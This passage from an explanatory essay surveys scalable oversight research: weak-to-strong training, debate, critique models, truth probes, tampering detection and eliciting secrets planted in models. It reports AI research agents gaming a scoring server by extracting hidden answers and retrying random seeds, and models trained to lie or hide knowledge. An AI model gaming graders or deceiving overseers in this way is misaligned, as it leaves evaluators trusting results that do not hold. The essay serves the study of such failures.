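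P(answer | label) ∝ P(label | answer) × P(answer).

The first factor on the right describes how reliable the teacher is on that kind of example, and the second is the student's prediction before it sees the label. Where the teacher is unreliable, the student's prediction outweighs the label.

Not all of the methods generalized well. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) reports that the best one scored 0.94 on checking mathematics and 0.47 on checking code. The second best scored 0.75 on mathematics and made the results on code worse. The researchers also tried the Bayesian method on Claude Sonnet 4, a much larger model, with the company's production training system. The method improved the score by half a point, which is within the noise. The larger model's preferences, as the researchers measured them, were too weak to correct the labels. They suspect that a better way of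 eliciting those preferences would help, and they had tried only one method at this scale.

The agents also cheated in ways that none of the researchers had predicted. In mathematics, one ignored the teacher and relied on the most common answer to each problem, which was usually right. In coding, agents ran the programs to see whether they worked, which made the teacher unnecessary. Because they could submit unlimited predictions to a scoring server, agents tried many random starting points and kept whichever scored best. They extracted hidden answers by changing one prediction at a time and watching the score. The researchers caught and disqualified such entries, but when they patched one weakness, the agents found others. In mathematics and coding, some tricks that exploited patterns in the data also worked on test questions drawn from a different distribution, which might have been expected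 to expose them.

The researchers used PGR as a proxy for what they wanted, which was ways to supervise a stronger model. The agents looked for anything that raised PGR, as premise 3 predicts. The researchers could repair the damage because they held the correct answers and could read the agents' code. The agents' search also depended on those answers, because the server used them to score every attempt. The PGR of 0.97 therefore shows how quickly agents can find a method when they have a reliable grader, but it is much weaker evidence about supervision without one.

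A follow-up, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026), had more success with transfer. Agents running Claude Opus 4.8 tried to reduce ten known faults, including deception and compliance with requests designed to get round a model's rules. Their best methods greatly reduced the faults and also worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. As the title indicates, researchers had already characterised these faults well enough to measure them. The paper also describes how agents could cheat by secretly using benchmark data and still get a method past an automated review.

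### Goods without an answer key

These experiments count against the strongest reading of premise 3, on which a capable model always follows its supervisor's score where score and truth differ. Students often did better than the labels they were trained on. But calculating PGR requires correct answers, both to mark the student and to train the ceiling model. Nobody has correct answers about whether a conversation left Bob better informed about how to vote, so researchers can only measure PGR on questions with known answers and argue that the result carries over.

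That argument is weakest for reward modelling, where people's preferences serve as the correct answers. A student with a PGR of 100 per cent would predict those preferences as well as a model trained on them directly. If people prefer the pitch to the briefing, so would the student. The low recovery in 2023 showed that even the proxy was hard to learn from a weak teacher, and the agents' 0.97 shows that it can be learned much better. Neither number measures how far people's preferences differ from what is good for them.

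These experiments also use known answers before the final measurement. Burns and colleagues checked their methods against correct answers many times during development, although they held out GPT-4 and about half of the language tasks. Trust functions learn from correct labels, and Li and Cai prove that some correct labels are necessary in their setting. This may be acceptable for a good that people can verify only slowly and at great expense, because a few careful checks could show which supervisors and methods to rely on. If nobody can verify the good, such checks are impossible and the method has to be chosen on some other basis.

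Questions about what ought to happen are the least likely to have agreed answers. *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* tested existing methods on such questions and found that they often gave overconfident answers. The researchers could detect this because they had built the datasets and knew which questions had no settled answer. In real use, the paper warns, there would be no correct labels to compare with, so a method could fail without anyone noticing.

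## Experiments that help a weak judge check more

When correct labels are missing, developers can try to help people produce them, as Bob's friend did by pointing out what the pitch omitted. Scalable oversight means methods that let a limited evaluator judge work it could not judge alone, usually with help from other AI systems. If these methods work, they would weaken premise 1, that systems will know things their evaluators cannot check.

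### Following one disputed step

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed a game for two AI systems and a human judge. The systems answer a question and take turns making short statements, and the judge picks the system that gave the most true and useful information. Only one can win, so each gains by exposing the other's mistakes. The proposal rests on the hope that lying is harder than refuting a lie, in which case the best way to win is to tell the truth.

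Counting prime numbers shows how a judge could settle a question too large to work through. Suppose the first debater claims that there are 26 primes below 100, when there are 25. The judge asks for the total in two parts, and the debater reports 15 primes from 0 to 49 and 11 from 50 to 99. These add up to 26, so if the total is wrong, at least one of the parts is wrong too. The opponent knows that the second part contains only 10 primes and disputes that count. The first debater then has to split that part, and after seven splits the dispute has narrowed to the number 91, which the first debater counted as prime. The judge checks that 91 = 7 × 13 and declares the opponent the winner. For all the numbers up to a trillion, about 40 splits would be enough.

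The full argument is a tree, with the total at the top and a claim about each number at the bottom. The debate follows only one path down the tree, which is enough because the opponent knows where any false claim is and can choose the path that leads to it. If the first debater has told the truth everywhere, no path leads to a false claim.

Irving and colleagues connected this to complexity theory, which classifies problems by the time and memory needed to solve them. Their judge is a program H that runs in polynomial time, meaning that its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length. If a single AI system gives this judge a solution to inspect, the judge can settle the questions in a class called NP, those with solutions that are quick to check. In a debate about a question *q*, the first debater can always win if

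∃x₀ ∀x₁ ∃x₂ … H(*q*, x₀, x₁, x₂, …) = 1.

In words, the first debater has an opening statement, then a further statement for whatever the opponent replies, and so on, until the judge says yes. If the number of statements can grow polynomially with the length of the question, debates with optimal players can settle every question in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes.

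The theorem assumes perfect play, which could take unlimited computing power, and Irving and colleagues offered it only as an analogy. People are also less dependable than the program H because they tend to accept arguments for what they already believe. It was unclear whether debate could correct a person's mistaken moral view.

In a small, somewhat encouraging experiment with handwritten digits, the debaters saw a whole image, while the judge, a simple classifier, saw only six pixels. With six random pixels, the judge identified 59.4 per cent of the digits. When an honest debater and a liar took turns choosing which pixels to reveal, the honest one won 88.9 per cent of the time if the liar had to name a false digit in advance, and 74.4 per cent if the liar could change its answer. Neither debater could lie about a pixel. Debate needs some evidence of this kind that the judge can trust.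 For example, it can't settle how a coin landed if nobody ever reveals the coin.

### Arguments with a flaw that nobody can find

Barnes and Christiano's 2020 report *Debate update* described a serious problem in debates between people on physics questions in front of human judges. A dishonest debater could often build an argument that both sides knew was wrong but that neither could find the mistake in.

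For example, suppose the debate is about whether a very large number is prime, and the number is the product of two huge primes. Both debaters can run a fast test that shows it isn't prime without finding its factors. The dishonest debater claims that it is prime, divides the possible factors into ranges, and claims that no range contains a factor. The opponent knows that one of these claims about the ranges is false, but would have to factor the number to discover which, and that could take far too long.

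A judge could learn to distrust this trick, since factoring is well known to be hard. The physics arguments were harder to recognise. To build one, a debater picks a supporting claim that is probably true if their answer is right and has about an even chance of being true if it is wrong. They then do the same for that claim, and so on. If the answer is wrong, they soon have a collection of plausible false claims to build on. The judge sees a long argument in which almost every step is correct, one debater who thinks a mistake is unlikely, and another who insists there is one somewhere. A long honest argument looks much the same when the other debater attacks it. If one step in 1,000 is wrong, checking a random step has only a 1 in 1,000 chance of finding it.

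Shorter arguments may not be possible. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* explains that a computation that is short for an AI can become infeasibly long when every step must be simple enough for a person to judge. Barnes and Christiano point out that a human expert can often be justifiably 90 per cent confident in an answer but unable to write out, in a reasonable time, an argument that a layperson could check. The expert relies on concepts learned from long experience. A capable AI system would have many such concepts, so debate may work least well for the knowledge that makes the system useful.

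*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) changed the rules of debate so that the honest side no longer has to find the flaw. A prover breaks its claim into a few subclaims, and an estimator estimates the probability that each is true. The prover then chooses a subclaim, says whether the estimator's probability for it is too high or too low, and must break that subclaim down in the next round. In the last round, a human judges the remaining claim. The prover receives a larger reward for finding larger errors, but only if it gets their direction right.

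Suppose one of five subclaims is false and neither side can tell which. The estimator gives each an 80 per cent chance of being true. The prover will probably choose a true subclaim, so the estimator is off by only 0.2. If the prover hides the flaw again in the next round, the error shrinks to 0.04, so the prover gains very little by hiding it.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that, for any prover strategy, some estimator can limit the prover's reward using only moderately more computation than the prover uses. With *d* levels of subclaims, a prover that is right on a fraction *f* of questions earns at most about *f*/ρ^(*d*+1) on average. An honest prover with a suitable argument earns at least 1/ρ^(*d*+1), so the reward favors correct answers.

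A suitable argument is stable, meaning that small errors cannot easily overturn it, and ρ measures how sensitive it is to them. If each subclaim has at most an ε chance of being wrong, the conclusion has at most a ρε chance of changing. For example, if two-thirds of studies find that a drug works, a quarter of those positive studies would have to be wrong before the majority changed, so ρ is 4. If an argument has 100 parts and needs every one of them, ρ is 100. Correct but fragile arguments will often lose, so the method gives up some usefulness for safety. The first version of the paper defined stability incorrectly, which broke its main theorem, but three of its authors have since fixed the error.

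Both theorems treat human judgement of the simplest claims as the truth. They show how a judge's reliability on small questions could extend to large ones, but neither protects against mistakes people make on the small questions.

### Flaws a model detects and flaws it can explain

A debate can be reduced to an answer and one criticism of it. Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022), in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, trained language models at OpenAI to criticise short summaries. People who saw the model's criticisms found about 50 per cent more flaws than people working alone. In a stricter test, writers hid a flaw in each summary. Readers working alone found it 27 per cent of the time, and readers with the model's help found it 45 per cent of the time. The writers judged about the same share of the readers' criticisms valid in both groups, 71 per cent with help and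 73 per cent without, so the readers with help were not just accepting any criticism they saw.

Saunders and colleagues also tested whether the models could explain every flaw they detected. They compared two ways of choosing between a pair of answers a model had written. In one, the model chose the answer it considered less likely to contain a flaw. In the other, it criticised both answers, and people chose the one with the less serious valid criticism. If the model's own choices turn out better, it has detected something that its criticisms don't convey.

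The model's own choices were better than those guided by the criticisms for summaries and a type of logic puzzle, but worse for addition and reading-comprehension questions. For summaries, the gap between the two was about the same in small and large models. Larger models wrote more helpful criticisms of their own answers, even though those answers were harder to fault, but they also became better at detecting flaws. A model's world model can therefore improve without a matching improvement in the information it gives the judge.

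Some of the gap may have an innocent explanation. A model might suspect a mistake because it recognises a careless writer's style, not because it has noticed an error. The suspicion may well be right, but it gives the judge nothing to check. This kind of help only works if the system can explain its reasons, and some of the latent knowledge that ELK is meant to draw out may never be put into words.

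Researchers often test oversight by sandwiching, in which people use a model to do a task that neither they nor the model can do as well as experts. Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, used known correct answers in place of the experts. People who could chat with an unreliable assistant did substantially better than the assistant alone, and better than they did without it. So an imperfect assistant can help people check more, at least when it has not been trained to win their approval.

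### What the judge could not see

Two large studies of debate in 2024 reached different conclusions, largely because they differed in what they withheld from the judge. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) asked questions about science-fiction stories that only the debaters could read. The debaters could quote from the stories, and a tool marked each genuine quotation as verified.

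| Help given to the judge | Human judges correct | AI judges correct |
|---|---|---|
| None | 60% | 48% |
| One adviser, who argues for a wrong answer half the time | 78% | 54% |
| Debate between two models | 88% | 76% |

In earlier work, people who had read the whole story scored about 89 per cent, so debate nearly made up for the judges not seeing it. The judges also became more accurate as the debaters became more persuasive, and less accurate as a lone adviser, known as a consultant, became more persuasive. Defenders of debate hope for this pattern, but the verified quotations mattered a great deal because, as Khan and colleagues acknowledge, a debater with the wrong answer could otherwise have invented a different story that supported it.

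In *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) tested debate on nine tasks, with weaker AI models as judges. In three of them, the debaters had an article that the judge could not see. Debate again helped all but the weakest judge, though judges did better when they read the article themselves. In the other tasks, on subjects such as mathematics, logic and science, the judge had the same information as the debaters but less ability. Debate there gave little or no advantage over letting the judge answer alone.

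The difference matters for premise 1 because a debater can quote from a document the judge lacks, but quotations may not be enough if the judge lacks understanding. The success with hidden stories is therefore better evidence that debate can bring facts to a judge's attention than that it can help a judge follow reasoning beyond their ability.

Debate still did better than consultancy on every type of task. Kenton and colleagues also let the adviser choose which answer to defend, which is closer to how people would use such a system. Judges then believed a lone adviser about as readily when it was wrong as when it was right. When an opponent argued against the adviser, judges noticed wrong answers more often but also rejected some right ones. Rewarding a lone adviser for convincing the judge could therefore reinforce its mistakes.

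People have a similar weakness. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) reports experiments in which language models tried to change people's answers to factual questions. When people were unsure, the models were equally persuasive whether they argued for the truth or for a falsehood. People who were already confident of the truth were harder to mislead, but 45 per cent of the answers people gave with at least 90 per cent confidence were wrong. Arguing for the truth also gave models less of an advantage than it gave human persuaders. These conversations had no opposing debater, so they show the problem that debate is supposed to solve.

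### When a critic helps

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) studied debate in which the judge could see everything. A strong model, the proposer, wrote a solution to a problem and argued for it. A critic, another copy of the same model, decided whether it agreed and explained why. A weaker model then judged whether the solution was correct. The comparison condition had no critic. The problems were 976 programming tasks and 120 logic puzzles with coloured grids, and the researchers could use mechanical checks to mark the judge's verdicts on all of them.

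They scored judges by macro-F1, which gives equal weight to performance on correct and incorrect solutions, so a judge can't do well by approving everything. They also read a sample of transcripts, and all of them for some pairings, to see whether the judge had done its own checking. The last column below gives the share of correct verdicts in which the judge did its own checking.

| Problems | Strong model | Judge | Change in score with a critic | Judge did its own checking, without → with a critic |
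|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code | Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | +14.0 points (+7.3 with a simpler prompt) | 99% → 98% |
| Logic | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | +14.0 | 88% → 91% |
| Logic | Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | +15.7 | 100% → 100% |
| Code | gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | +1.4 (no clear effect) | 82% → 31% |
| Code | Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | −0.2 (no clear effect) | 67% → 53% |

The three successful pairings differed from the two failed ones in two ways. First, the critic was better at telling correct solutions from incorrect ones than the judge was when it saw only the problem and the solution. In the failed pairings, the critic had no real advantage. Second, the judges in the successful pairings treated the critic's objections as claims to check. Judges in the failed pairings tended to summarise the objections as testimony, and checked less themselves than they did without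 a critic.

Debate helped only when the critic knew something that the judge did not. Being better at checking solutions than at writing them was not enough, because the strong model had that advantage in all five pairings and debate made no difference in two of them.

Where debate worked, it lowered judges' approval rate for incorrect solutions by 7 to 10 percentage points and left their approval rate for correct ones about the same. The drop is especially useful for training, because rewarding a wrong answer teaches a system to produce more like it.

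Judges who saw only the opening statements scored about as well as judges who also saw the rebuttals, and in the successful pairings the two gave the same verdict 94 to 99 per cent of the time. Kenton and colleagues had also found no benefit from extra rounds. The PSPACE theorem, however, depends on long debates in which each reply narrows the dispute. An answer and one criticism take a judge only one step beyond NP. The experiments so far are therefore better evidence that criticism from a second model helps a judge than that a long debate does. Debaters might benefit more from later rounds if they were trained to use them, but these experiments relied on prompting and did not train debaters to win.

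Five pairings are also too few to separate the two conditions, since both held in the same three pairings and failed in the other two. General ability could explain part of the pattern. In the successful pairings, the judge's score was within three points of the critic's, so the judge depended heavily on the critic being right. Elasky and colleagues recommend testing both conditions before using debate to provide rewards. Their advice is sensible for code, but without correct answers to compare against, nobody can measure whether the critic is better than the judge.

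*Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek and colleagues, 2025) studies whether oversight keeps up as AI systems become more capable. It estimates the chance that a chain of models, each supervising a stronger one, would succeed across a gap of 400 points on Elo, the rating scale used in chess. The estimate was 51.7 per cent for debate and between 9 and 14 per cent for three other oversight games, and it fell further as the supervised systems grew stronger.

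### The judgements that remain

Irving, who helped propose debate in 2018, and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute have since described some of its limits. In *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) consider a plan to have AI agents do most alignment research. Each generation of agents would help estimate the probability that the next one is scheming, meaning that it is pursuing a hidden objective. They argue that even if the agents doing the research are not trying to sabotage it, the agents could produce a convincing safety assessment that is badly wrong.

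The difficulty comes from what they call hard-to-supervise tasks, which lack clear criteria and on which human judgement is systematically wrong. A task can lack clear criteria and still be easy to supervise. Few people could define exactly what a bus looks like, but people reliably recognise one in a photograph. Judging which scientific ideas are worth pursuing is much harder. Nineteenth-century physicists widely believed that light travelled through an invisible substance called the aether, until new experiments and then Einstein's special relativity persuaded physicists otherwise.

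Breaking a hard task into smaller ones can leave some pieces that are still hard to judge. Suppose researchers test for deception in a small model that they trained to deceive. Someone still has to decide how far the result applies to a different, far more capable system. Experts may disagree, and splitting the question again may only produce more questions of the same kind. Bowkis and colleagues accept that decomposition is useful whenever the pieces are easier to judge than the whole, but they consider it an open question how often this is true in alignment research.

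Combining the parts is a separate problem from checking them. In the prime-counting debate, the judge only had to add the parts. In a safety assessment, each part gives a probability, and the errors in different parts may have a common cause. Suppose ten papers all suggest that a system is safe, and each has a 20 per cent chance of being misleading. If their errors are independent, the chance that all ten are misleading is about one in ten million. If they all rely on one assumption that has a 20 per cent chance of being false, the chance is 20 per cent. A reviewer could check each paper carefully, find no errors, and still be far too confident that the system is safe.

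Such common causes are hard to list. Agents share training data and often the same underlying network, human reviewers share blind spots, and whole fields share methods. Prover–estimator debate lets the estimator describe how a few subclaims depend on each other. But in the proof, the computation the estimator needs includes a factor of 2^(3*q*) for *q* subclaims taken together, which is already about a billion for ten. The calculation would be easier if an agent selected a few key papers, but people would have to trust its selection.

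Training can also concentrate errors where reviewers miss them. Suppose reviewers can spot 80 of every 100 mistakes in an agent's work. They mark the agent down for those 80, so training removes many of them, but the other 20 go unpenalized. The work becomes more accurate, but reviewers can detect few of the remaining mistakes. If some of those mistakes also make the work more convincing, training will encourage them. Reviewers may miss even more if agents make mistakes that no human colleague would and produce so much work that reviewers have to hurry.

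This is a prediction, without a measurement of how often such errors would survive a good review. It applies most strongly where discovering a mistake late would be dangerous. Physicists eventually abandoned the aether, but people might release a dangerous system before they discovered that its safety assessment was wrong. Bowkis and colleagues suggest testing oversight methods on tasks that experts can judge and non-experts cannot, or on finished research that a model has not seen. Both would give experimenters correct answers to compare with.

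### Goods with checkable parts

Some of the goods in Christiano's 2019 list seem suited to this kind of help. A person's effective control over their wealth breaks down into fairly definite questions about who can move the money, whether the bank will honour a withdrawal, and what the contracts allow. A critic who finds one bad clause can show it to a judge who would never have read the whole contract. Much of what Bob needs to know about Alice's record can be checked the same way. If the pitch leaves out an unpopular vote, a critic can cite the vote and Bob can look it up.

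Preventing crime is only partly like this. An auditor can check whether police recorded a sample of complaints properly, and a critic could suggest where to look. But argument can't reveal crimes that left no record, just as two debaters who see only the SmartVault's video can't prove what is behind the photograph. Someone has to gather new evidence, perhaps by surveying victims. Judging whether a policy caused a fall in crime also means estimating what would have happened without it, and several studies may share the same doubtful assumption about that.

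Helping a judge find the truth is harder still when accurate statements add up to a misleading impression. Barnes and Christiano ran into this problem in their debates and added a question about which answer was better, given everything both sides had said. The honest debater could then challenge the misleading impression directly. This helps if the judge can recognise the problem once someone points it out, but the question is again about the whole argument.

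Questions about how to live, or which candidate would bring about the society Bob hopes for, may be impossible to break into smaller questions. A critic can correct the facts that bear on them, but people weigh those facts differently. Some practical questions are also circular. Saunders and colleagues give the example of how to solve climate change, which raises difficult economic questions that in turn depend on predictions about the climate. They also note that when people's preferences differ, every answer may be open to some valid criticism until someone decides how to settle the disagreement.

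## Experiments that read knowledge from a model's internal states

Debate and criticism can reveal only what a model puts into words, and Saunders and colleagues found that their models detected flaws in summaries that the models' criticisms did not convey. Some researchers therefore examine the numbers a network computes on the way to its answer, as the SmartVault's reporter was meant to do. The impossibility theorem of Friedl and colleagues does not rule out this approach.

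The relevance of these experiments to hard-to-measure goods depends on three things. The first is whether the researchers already knew the hidden fact, which they usually must to check that they read it correctly from the model. The second is whether a method that works on cases people can check also works on cases they can't. The third is what happens once developers start rewarding a model based on these readings.

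### How a probe works

As a language model processes a text, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers, called activations, for every word fragment. A linear probe is a very small model that takes one such list, φ, and computes

*p* = σ(θ·φ + *b*),

where θ is a list of weights, *b* is a constant, and σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. In effect, the probe picks a direction in the space of activations and measures how far along it a text lies. To train a probe for truth, researchers run statements such as "Paris is the capital of France" and "Lyon is the capital of France" through the model and record the activations. They then adjust θ and *b* until *p* is high for the true statements and low for the false ones. The language model itself does not change.

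Researchers keep the probe simple because a large network used as a probe might work out the capital of France itself, whereas a probe that just takes a weighted sum of the model's activations can succeed only if the model has already done most of the computation.

A probe's success doesn't establish what its direction represents. If people can judge all the training statements correctly, the direction might represent "this is true", "most people would call this true" or "the model is about to say yes". The probe could therefore be a direct translator or a human simulator, just as the SmartVault's reporter could.

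### A search without labels

People make mistakes when they label data, so Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, tried to find truth without labels. They relied instead on the fact that yes and no cannot both be correct answers to a clear question.

Their method, contrast-consistent search or CCS, takes a question such as "Are cats mammals?" and writes it out twice, once with the answer "Yes" (*x*⁺) and once with "No" (*x*⁻). The most obvious difference between the two texts is the last word. To remove it, the method subtracts the average activations of all the "Yes" texts from each "Yes" text, and does the same for the "No" texts. A probe then gives each text a probability of being true, and training looks for the weights that minimise the average, over all the questions, of

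[*p*(*x*⁺) − (1 − *p*(*x*⁻))]² + min{*p*(*x*⁺), *p*(*x*⁻)}².

The left-hand term is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1. A probe could achieve that by outputting 0.5 for everything, but the right-hand term penalises this. A probe that gives 0.9 and 0.2 has a loss of 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05, while one that gives 0.5 and 0.5 has a loss of 0.25.

On ten sets of questions, CCS was right 71.2 per cent of the time on average. Asking the models directly gave 67.2 per cent, after correcting for their bias towards particular answers, and a probe trained on correct labels reached 83.7 per cent. Burns and colleagues tested for latent knowledge more directly by putting a series of wrongly answered questions before each new one, to induce more wrong answers. This had little effect on most of the models, but the accuracy of one, UnifiedQA, fell from 80.4 to 70.9 per cent. CCS on the same model stayed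 accurate, at 83.8 per cent compared with 82.1 before.

All of these questions had well-defined answers that the researchers knew. A probe that gets everything backwards has exactly the same loss as one that gets everything right, so the researchers also used the answers for one small step, choosing whichever way round scored better. They described how logic might in principle make this choice instead.

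### Any consistent feature will do

*Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2023) proves that the loss does not single out truth. For any property *h* that is 1 for some questions and 0 for the rest, such as whether the question contains the letter z, setting *p*(*x*⁺) = *h* and *p*(*x*⁻) = 1 − *h* makes both terms of the loss zero for every question. Whether a typical rater would answer yes is also a property of this kind, so a perfect human simulator has zero loss.

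The proof does not show that the search will find such a probe. Whether it does depends on which features stand out in the activations, so Farquhar and colleagues added a prominent feature unrelated to sentiment. They gave Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model, film reviews to classify as positive or negative, and ended each prompt with either "Banana" or "Shed" at random. The accuracy of CCS on the reviews fell to chance. Many of the probes, which differed only in their random starting points, had instead learned to perfectly separate prompts ending in "Banana" from those ending in "Shed".

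In a more realistic version, the prompt included a randomly chosen opinion of the review and attributed it to an expert whom everyone agrees with. The probes then recovered the expert's opinion instead of the review's sentiment, though Farquhar and colleagues point out that the probes may only have detected whether the word "positive" or "negative" appeared twice. In a model tuned to follow instructions, the effect was weaker unless the prompt repeated the opinion several times.

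The most troubling case involved a character whose dislike of capitalism the prompt never stated. The model saw examples in which she classified texts by topic and, because of this dislike, got every text about a company wrong. Almost half of the CCS probes then gave the wrong answers she would give on new texts about companies, while doing well on all the other topics. Tests on only those other topics would have made the probes look like good truth detectors.

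Farquhar and colleagues also found that CCS mostly agreed with a standard statistical method that ignores consistency, so the consistency requirement probably contributed little to the original results. They cite Levinstein and Herrmann's *Still no lie detector for language models* (2023), which found that CCS sometimes learned features unrelated to truth and argued that consistency alone could not guarantee that it would find truth. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) attributes the problem to an unstated assumption. Subtracting the averages removes the most prominent difference between the two texts, and CCS then picks up the next most prominent one, which may not be knowledge. Researchers now use a model's consistency mainly to produce training labels.

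### Models that err on cue

A probe trained with labels avoids some of this, but people can reliably label only the questions they can answer. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models* (Mallen, Brumley and colleagues, 2023) tested whether such a probe still works on harder questions that the model itself answers incorrectly.

"Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models" fine-tuned eight open models on each of 12 sets of questions, which made 96 "quirky" models. Each learned to answer correctly when the prompt contained one name and to make a particular mistake when it contained another. On addition problems, for example, the mistake was to accept a sum whose first digit was one too high. On questions about whether a city lies in the northern hemisphere, it was to say yes if the city lay east of Greenwich. These are learnable mistakes of the kind that Theorem 5.1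 describes, and training had rewarded the models for making them.

In the main test, the researchers trained the probes on the easiest quarter of the questions, with the truthful name in the prompt, and tested them on the hardest quarter, with the name that triggers mistakes. They scored each probe by the chance that it ranks a random true statement above a random false one. A probe that had learned the model's mistakes scored 0.53, and one that had learned the right answers scored 0.87. The table shows how much of that gap three probes recovered.

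| Probe | Training data | Gap recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Trained with labels, comparing the two possible answers | Easy questions, truthful name | 75% |
| CCS | Easy questions, truthful name | 54% |
| CCS | All questions, both names | 15% |

The best probe recovered 89 per cent when the questions were no harder than those it was trained on. CCS did worst in the last row, although its main attraction was that it could learn from unlabelled questions.

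Mallen and colleagues showed that a model can give wrong answers because of its training and still hold the right ones in a form that a simple probe can read. The result depended on the layer they probed and the wording of the prompts. Probes in the middle layers tended to track the truth, but those in later layers sometimes tracked the answer the model was about to give. The researchers chose a layer using only the easy questions, which an overseer could also have done. When they wrote the prompts for one model in many different styles, the average recovery fell from 63 to 41 per cent, and adding the same closing question to every prompt brought it back to 61.

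The researchers also trained a detector only on easy, truthful cases, to flag any case where the model's internal states looked different. It distinguished mistaken contexts from truthful ones with a score of about 0.95. The detector doesn't supply the right answer, but an overseer could use it to decide when to stop relying on the model's answers.

The "hard" questions involved things like longer numbers and smaller cities, so people knew every answer. Fine-tuning also rewarded each model for being right whenever the truthful name appeared, which encouraged it to keep the truth separate from the mistake. Training may encourage this less when a model's raters all share one blind spot and never correct it.

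### Sensors that code can fool

*Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues, 2023) came closer to the original SmartVault. Its vault is a list in a short computer program, and the diamond is an item in the list. Some lines of code protect the diamond and others try to steal it. Three sensors report the greatest shine in the vault, the greatest hardness, and whether the word "Diamond" appears when the program prints the contents. One line of code can swap the diamond for an equally hard rock, and another can make the vault print "Diamond" whatever it holds.

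A language model first learns to predict the sensors' readings from the code. The task is then to adapt the model to detect whether the diamond is actually there. The training data includes simple programs in which nothing fools the sensors, and complicated programs with the sensors' readings but no label for the diamond's presence.

The technique that worked best on most of the datasets uses failed tampering attempts. If one camera shows a diamond and another shows an empty shelf, somebody has probably tampered with one of them. Roger and colleagues trained a probe to distinguish these contradictory cases from simple, trusted ones. They hoped the probe would also detect tampering that had fooled every sensor, since the model might represent successful and failed attempts similarly.

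On the vault programs, four techniques clearly beat the simple baselines, but the paper gives conflicting accounts of whether they came close to a probe trained on the true answers. On a set of stories about an AI that may deceive its auditors, the best technique was helpful but far from perfect. On the most realistic dataset, where the task was to tell whether a program was correct or merely passed its tests, no technique did much better than the baselines. The group's own summary, *Benchmarks for measurement tampering detection*, concludes that nothing they tried came close to reliably matching a detector trained on the true answers.

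### Facts that a model encodes but does not state

In the 2023 experiments, researchers deliberately created a gap between what a model represents and what it says. In *Inside-Out*, Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025) looked for a gap that nobody had created on purpose. They asked three open models, with seven to nine billion parameters, about 1,700 facts that each have a single right answer, such as who wrote a book or which company made a vehicle. For each question, they sampled 1,000 answers from the model and added the right one if it was missing.

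The study defined knowledge by how well a scoring method ranks answers to a question. Every right answer, however phrased, is paired with every wrong one, and *K* is the share of pairs in which the right answer scores higher. The score can be external, based on the model's output probabilities, or internal, from a probe on its activations. One example question asks which company produces the Volvo B58, a bus that shares its name with a BMW engine.

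| Answer | Correct? | Chance that the model generates it | Model's rating when asked if it is true | Probe's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Volvo Buses | Yes | about 0 | 0.980 | 0.465 |
| Volvo | Yes | 0.012 | 0.926 | 0.080 |
| BMW Group | No | 0.001 | 0.980 | 0.065 |
| BMW engines | No | about 0 | 0.245 | 0.028 |
| BMW | No | 0.761 | 0.941 | 0.024 |
| Stellantis | No | about 0 | about 0 | 0.002 |
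| ***K*** | | 3/8 | 5/8 | 8/8 |

The probe's *K* was on average 40 per cent higher, in relative terms, than that of the best outside method. The difference was 57 per cent for Google's Gemma and 14 per cent for Meta's Llama, which was better at rating answers when asked. For 9 per cent of the questions, the probe ranked the right answer above every wrong one even though the model never produced it in 1,000 attempts.

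Nobody had rewarded these models for hiding anything about buses, so latent knowledge can be an accident of how a model generates text, and finding some is not a sign of deceit. Gekhman and colleagues also supplied the missing answers themselves. A probe of this kind can recognise a right answer but cannot propose one, so to use it to find a fact that nobody knows, a person or a system would first have to include that fact among the candidate answers.

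### Planted secrets and hidden beliefs

Later work again planted knowledge in models, but also made them deny it when asked. In *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) trained one model to give hints about a secret word, another to obey instructions written in a simple code, and another to tailor its advice to the user's gender. A smaller model, acting as auditor, then used various tools to try to guess each secret.

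Some tools read a model's internal states. The logit lens, for example, converts a middle layer's activations into the words the model would produce if it stopped at that layer. In ordinary conversations, these tools helped the auditor in most settings. The same readings were mostly useless when the researchers took them from the model before its secret-keeping training, so the useful information came from the secret the model had learned.

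When the auditor asked for the secret outright, a cruder method worked better than the internal tools. It starts the model's reply with words such as "My secret is" and lets the model continue. This succeeded more than 90 per cent of the time in two of the three settings. The internal tools did worse partly because a model can refuse a question without using its secret, in which case the activations may not contain the secret. Reading internal states reveals only what the model is computing at that moment, which may leave out much of what it has learned.

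In an earlier draft, the internal tools looked unrealistically effective because the narrow training had left signs of the secret throughout one model's activations. The tools worked much less well once Cywiński and colleagues mixed unrelated conversations into the training. A secret planted for an experiment may therefore be easier to read than one a model picks up in ordinary training.

Cooney (2026), in *Did you lie?*, tested how well lie detectors carry over from easy cases to harder ones. In the easy cases, a prompt led the models to lie. All four detectors improved on these cases as the models became more capable, across 31 open models with between two billion and a trillion parameters. For the harder cases, Cooney trained 13 models to believe one thing and say another, and verified the hidden beliefs in the reasoning the models wrote before answering. Every detector that used activations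 or output probabilities got much worse. The only detector that didn't was a model that read the written reasoning. It scored 0.82, where guessing would score 0.5, partly because the verification favoured beliefs that show up in such reasoning.

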